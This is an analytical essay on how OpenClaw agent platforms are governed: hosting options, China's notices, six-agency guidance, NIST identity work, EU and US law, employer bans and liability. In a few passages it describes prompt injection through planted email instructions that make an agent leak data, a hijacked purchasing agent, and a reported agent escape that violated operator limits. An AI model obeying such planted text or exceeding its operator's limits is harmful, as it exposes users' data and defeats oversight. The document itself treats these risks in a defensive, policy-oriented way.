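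People who don't want to run a server could also share one run by somebody they trust. An experimental OpenClaw tool gives each user a separate container with its own credentials and network. A university, a cooperative or a technically minded relative could use it to host agents and install updates for a few dozen people. Users would still depend on the host, but they could know the person responsible, and a break-in would expose dozens of people instead of millions.

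Local logs with outside checkpoints fit the local-first ideal well, because the party that holds the checkpoints has no power to stop the agent.

Confidential cloud computing is meant to let a host run large models without being able to read the prompts. Kleppmann and colleagues recommended end-to-end encryption for servers that only store files, but a server running a model has to decrypt the text, because a model can't practically work on text that stays encrypted throughout. In confidential computing, the processor decrypts the text inside a protected area that the rest of the server's software can't read. Before sending anything, your software requests a signed report of the code running there and stops if the code isn't the expected version.

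Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to check that the approved code doesn't leak data. Researchers have broken earlier versions of such hardware. Even if the protection holds, a planted instruction can make the agent send Ana's email to a stranger, because the agent is allowed to read it. The vendor can also refuse to serve users.

Some dependence on others remains in every set-up. A cloud model can change or disappear, even with confidential computing. A local model removes that dependence, but you need expensive hardware or have to accept a weaker agent. In either case, you still rely on the services where you have accounts and, unless you can check the code yourself, on whoever signs the updates.

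### Comparing losses at home and in the cloud

A fair comparison of incident rates would assign volunteers at random to the three set-ups, because people who choose to host their own agents differ from other users. A fourth group should use a vendor-hosted agent that runs the same open-weight model as the fully local group. If the fully local group had a higher incident rate than the fourth, the difference would come from where the agent runs, not from the model.

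Investigators would count confirmed losses per 1,000 agents a year, including losses to people like Ana who never chose the set-up. They should also count lockouts and withdrawn services, because counting only break-ins would leave out the harm local-first users are trying to avoid. If 1 per cent of home users and 0.5 per cent of hosted users suffered a loss each year, the study would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Half of the home users should get automatic updates and a separate machine, to show how much of any extra risk comes from today's defaults.

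No such trial could measure the risk of a breach that exposes all of a vendor's customers. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance is below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 years of operation without a breach, or 30 years from each of ten comparable companies. They could use the breach records of older cloud services as a rough guide, but few of those services had live access to their customers' mail, files and payments together.

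## Who sets the conditions and who enforces them

No single body decides whether an OpenClaw agent goes online. Anyone may copy, change and run the software. But an agent depends on things that other people control. An employer owns the office laptop and the network, the OpenClaw Foundation signs the official releases, a mail service can close an account, and a government can punish people and companies within its borders. Each of them can set conditions on access for some agents, and a few have done so.

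### China's notices to banks and state bodies

The firmest government action against OpenClaw came from China in March 2026. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), authorities sent notices to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, warning them against installing the software on office devices. Some employees could not install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. Some organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. These details come from people who asked to remain anonymous because the notices weren't public.

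Other bodies gave public advice at about the same time. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines for using OpenClaw, and that the central bank added a warning about AI in finance.

The notices were more like an IT department's ban than a law about software. The state was acting as owner of the banks and employer of the officials, so it could order inspections within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular, without first having to define an agent platform. For the same reason, the notices didn't cover people at home.

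Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. A government can want companies to sell agents without wanting those agents to run inside its largest banks.

### Official advice from six agencies

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian centre, ASD's ACSC, led the work. The guidance is stricter than much of the criticism of OpenClaw. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An agent that reads its owner's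 whole mailbox would go against both recommendations. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

Their practical advice combines ideas from several sides of the debate. Organisations should start an agent with little access, widen it in phases, and withdraw it if the agent fails. This is close to Anthropic's approach. By default, an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. It should have no write access to its own logs. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the organisation should refuse any agent or key that isn't in its registry.

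One invented scenario in the guidance shows why the agencies are so concerned about access. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when the agent is first deployed. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs record these as normal actions by a trusted agent.

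The guidance is not law, so a company breaks no rule by ignoring it, although after an accident a court or an insurer might ask why the company disregarded its own government's advice. Lawmakers would struggle to make the guidance compulsory as it stands. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature, and a term such as "low-risk" would need a much tighter definition before anyone could be fined under it.

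### The missing standard for agent identity

A registry works inside one company because that company decides what counts as an identity. Separate companies, such as a shop and an agent's owner, need a common format for identities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to work on this in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper that consists mostly of questions. These include how agents differ from other automated software and what information an agent's identity has to contain.

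According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the NIST project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. Investigators could then trace an action to the agent that took it, and then to the person or organisation that delegated the authority.

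The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a November conference session. NIST staff have also covered the subject in Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). But the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes a potential project and invites feedback on whether it would be worthwhile. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government itself had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies, as PYMNTS reported in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

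The US government has moved faster on incidents at AI laboratories. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include telling the people affected, notifying the government and publishing information. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that violate its operator's limits, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. OpenAI's escape in July seems to fit that definition. An OpenClaw agent that leaks a user's contacts because of a planted email doesn't, since an attacker directed it. Voluntary reports under this definition would therefore reveal little about the kind of harm ordinary users are most likely to suffer.

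### Binding law in Europe and bills in the United States

The European Union has binding rules, but most of them apply to an agent because of what it does or how a company sells it. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Systems for these uses must record events automatically and let people oversee them, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. OpenClaw's own ledger keeps records for 30 days, so an employer using it to sort applicants would need to export them. An agent that books trains probably wouldn't be high-risk. Under an amendment agreed in 2026, most of the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. The Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

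The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring security first. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of software sold in the EU must supply it with secure default settings. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, and users must be able to turn them off. The rules are much lighter for "stewards", non-profit bodies that support open-source software. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine them. The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward, although regulators would have to decide that. A company that sold an assistant built on OpenClaw would have the full duties of a manufacturer.

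In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major proposals on advanced AI before it, none of which was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

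These proposals mainly concern models, so OpenClaw could satisfy all of them even with its sandbox off. The exception might be the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the Act covered a model running inside someone else's software, a stranger harmed by an OpenClaw agent could have a claim against the model's vendor even if nobody could find the agent's owner. Vendors would then also have a strong reason to care which platforms use their models.

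### Employers' bans and what replaces them

Employers can more easily require approval before an agent platform gets network access than most governments can, because they control the devices, the network and the staff accounts, and can discipline anyone who gets around the rules. Lin cites no survey for the default bans he reports, and he was announcing a product meant to end them. But his claim doesn't make OpenClaw look good, and it is consistent with how little persistent agents had spread at work.

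Some organisations set their own conditions before the Foundation offered any. The United Nations University's *From laptop to organization* describes one such system. Its developers found that OpenClaw had no sign-in system suitable for an organisation, so they added one that uses corporate accounts and gave each user a separate hardened container. They suggest that a hackathon could use the same approach to set up 200 isolated workspaces for a weekend.

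OpenClaw's developers then began to seek business users directly. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, describes the August release as a step from a personal tool towards one an organisation could deploy for its employees. Public interest in OpenClaw had fallen far below its March peak, which probably made business users more valuable.

OpenClaw Enterprise, announced a month later, began at OpenAI, which donated it to the Foundation. Red Hat and NVIDIA have since helped develop it. It is free, runs on an organisation's own infrastructure, and lets the organisation replace the model or the sandbox with another supplier's. Lin considers it ready for internal pilots and promised version 1.0 by the end of the year, so an employer that lifted its ban in September would have been relying on unfinished software.

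OpenAI and Red Hat are among the companies piloting it. In *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, published in November, OpenAI says it protects its own persistent agents with a combination of trusted services that manage them, Codex's sandbox, automatic review of actions, separate agent identities, and monitoring. With these protections in place, OpenAI gives some OpenClaw agents full access to its code and plugins. One of them, Androidclaw, can trace a broken build to the change that caused it and fix it. It can also investigate a complaint about the app, write a fix and merge it.

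That is far more access than the six agencies advise. OpenAI may be right that its controls justify it. Lin quotes an OpenAI engineer who calls the agent "kinda game changing", but that praise is for its speed and usefulness and is weak evidence that the controls would stop an attack.

Microsoft has moved in a similar direction. In February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw's security risk to that of a virus. By May, Microsoft was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on OpenClaw. The warning and the testing are consistent, because a company can think software dangerous on an ordinary laptop and still test it in isolation. Commercial pressure may also have influenced the decision to test it.

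Employers set these conditions to protect themselves. A rule that keeps an agent away from the company's contracts does not protect a customer whose letters the agent is allowed to read.

### What the Foundation publishes, and OpenAI's several roles

The OpenClaw Foundation is more open about its software than many companies are. Besides the list of known limits, it publishes a scorecard that grades 50 parts of the system. It also publishes mathematical models of the riskiest ways someone could gain access, but warns that these models don't verify the code itself. It has set up councils on agent identity, agent profiles, evaluation and use in companies. Users can run a command that checks their settings and reports each problem under a fixed code. An employer could use those codes to trigger an alert whenever somebody weakens an installation's security.

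OpenClaw tells prospective business users that governance should make clear who controls the project's plans, who signs the software, and what happens when "any one vendor's incentives change". Steinberger has the final say on the plans, and the Foundation signs the releases. The third question is much harder to answer because of OpenAI's ties to the project. In the security post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger says that OpenAI provides the project with model use and a tool for finding flaws, and that he runs a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs.

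OpenAI also has its own always-on agents, called dots. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, follows rules set by its user, and has a separate check on its actions. So OpenAI supports OpenClaw, employs the person who makes OpenClaw's technical decisions, and offers a product that does much the same job. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used this position to steer the project. Still, a public rule requiring someone else to make any decision that affects a sponsor's competing product would be more reassuring than a general commitment to independence.

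As a last resort, the licence would let other developers continue the project under another name if a sponsor captured it. They wouldn't have the Foundation's signing identity or control of ClawHub, and most users would probably stay with the version they already had.

Moltbook's users have no such option, because Meta owns the site. Meta can limit how many agents a person registers, require stronger proof of ownership and remove accounts. It also has security staff and the money to compensate people, which Moltbook lacked under Schlicht. But Meta can only shut an agent out of Moltbook. The agent would keep running on its owner's computer, with the same access to the owner's mailbox.

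Anthropic and OpenAI choose how much to reveal about their containment. In its account of Claude's products, Anthropic describes four problems as risks it missed, with enough detail for other developers to avoid them. It had received some reports of these problems nearly a year before it published the account, though a delay can be sensible while engineers repair a flaw. A larger problem is that voluntary disclosure makes a company that describes its failures look worse than one that stays silent. Requiring all companies to report would remove that disadvantage and give outsiders comparable figures.

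### Four ways to enforce a condition

Lawmakers, employers and services could enforce conditions when somebody distributes agent software, before an agent connects to the network, when it tries to use an account, or after it causes harm. Conditions are hard to enforce at any of these points if the software is open source, because an owner can remove any limit that exists only in the code.

| Method | Who can enforce it | What a privately modified copy can escape |
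|---|---|---|
| Approval before connection | Employers, on their own devices and networks | Nearly everything outside those networks |
| Duties on defaults | Regulators, against companies that distribute the software | The default itself, which its owner can change |
| Liability after harm | Courts, against anyone they can identify | Nothing in principle, but a lot if nobody can find the owner |
| Conditions set by services | Banks, shops and mail providers | Little, unless the agent can pass as its owner |

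**Approval before connection** is the strictest method and the hardest to enforce in people's homes. An internet provider can't easily tell an agent from a person, since both send encrypted traffic to ordinary websites. A government could approve particular releases, but changing one line of code produces a different, unapproved release. To stop people from running these, it would have to ban unapproved software on personal computers and inspect those computers for it. That would be very intrusive, and nobody has yet counted the harms it would be meant to prevent.

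Approval systems also reject work they should accept. ClawHub, which screens only skills, closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose work an automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. A national approval system for agents would need people to hear such appeals, and the wait would hurt small developers most.

**Duties on defaults** would be much less demanding for everyone. The law would require whoever distributes a platform to ship it with the sandbox and login turned on, and owners could still change both. The law could cover open-source software where most people get it, such as official downloads and companies that sell ready-made installations. Someone else could publish a copy without the limits, but most newcomers would have no reason to look for it.

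Such a duty would change OpenClaw's policy of keeping "unattended local automation practical by default". The rule would need careful wording, because the danger Li and colleagues describe comes from a combination of features. A sensible version might bar an agent that reads text from strangers from running commands outside a sandbox until its owner allows it. That would not stop an agent from sending the wrong email from an account its owner had connected.

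Liability applies to people and companies whatever code they run, so they can't avoid it by modifying the software. It works only if victims can find someone to sue. Suppose €300 of precautions would remove a 1-in-20 chance of an owner causing a stranger a €10,000 loss. The precautions prevent an expected loss of €500, so they are worth buying. But if victims can trace the owner only one time in five, the precautions save the owner an expected €100, and an owner who thinks only about money won't buy them. Better records and a way to identify operators would therefore make liability more effective. An owner with no savings has even less to lose, which is an argument for insurance on agents that make large payments.

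EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and extends liability to private data that a defect destroys or corrupts. A company that sold an OpenClaw-based assistant could have to pay if a defect made it delete a customer's family photos. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who shared the same code for free would not be liable under it. Its list of damage doesn't include leaked contacts, so the victim of a leak would have to rely on data protection law.

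**Conditions set by services** cover the most agents run at home, because the service enforces them on its own computers. A bank could give each agent a separate card with a limit of €400 and ask the owner to confirm anything above it. The limit would apply whether the agent ran the official OpenClaw, a modified copy or software its owner wrote. The main way around such conditions is for an agent to log in as its owner and use the website as a person would. Services could reduce this by offering agents their own form of access that is easier to use, and a common identity standard would help a great deal.

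A service protects only the accounts it runs. Your bank can stop an agent from emptying your account but not from publishing your diary. Services also choose conditions that suit themselves. For example, a mail provider that sells its own assistant has an incentive to label competing assistants unsafe.

### Whether rules would entrench large firms

Steinberger's worry that vetting would shut out small projects is most justified when approval costs roughly the same regardless of a project's size. If approval costs €200,000, a company with five million users pays 4 cents per user, while a project with 2,000 users pays €100 per user. Large firms can also send staff to the committees that write the standards, so the standards may end up describing what those firms already do.

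This objection is much stronger against some rules than others. A duty to turn on a sandbox is a small burden when good sandboxes are free. The EU's approach also spares volunteers, since the heaviest duties fall on companies that sell software. OpenClaw Enterprise suggests that large firms will sometimes pay for security that others can use for free, though a small project that relies on their code needs them to stay interested.

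Large firms also benefit when there are no rules, because an IT department without a trusted standard tends to ban unfamiliar software and buy from a vendor it knows. A small project could gain from a public test that it can run for free, because it could show the results to people who now refuse its software. Regulators could require services to admit any agent that meets the published conditions, including a competitor's, and to let developers appeal a refusal. The objection remains strong against compulsory approval before release and against private conditions with no appeal.

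Exempting small projects also carries a risk, because an agent platform can stop being small within days, as OpenClaw did in January. Suppose a law had applied to platforms with over 10,000 users and allowed six months to comply. OpenClaw would have crossed the threshold within days, but it would not have had to protect its users until the summer. A shorter deadline for the easiest protections, such as a required login, would have covered more of those users without requiring as much of a weekend project as of a large company.
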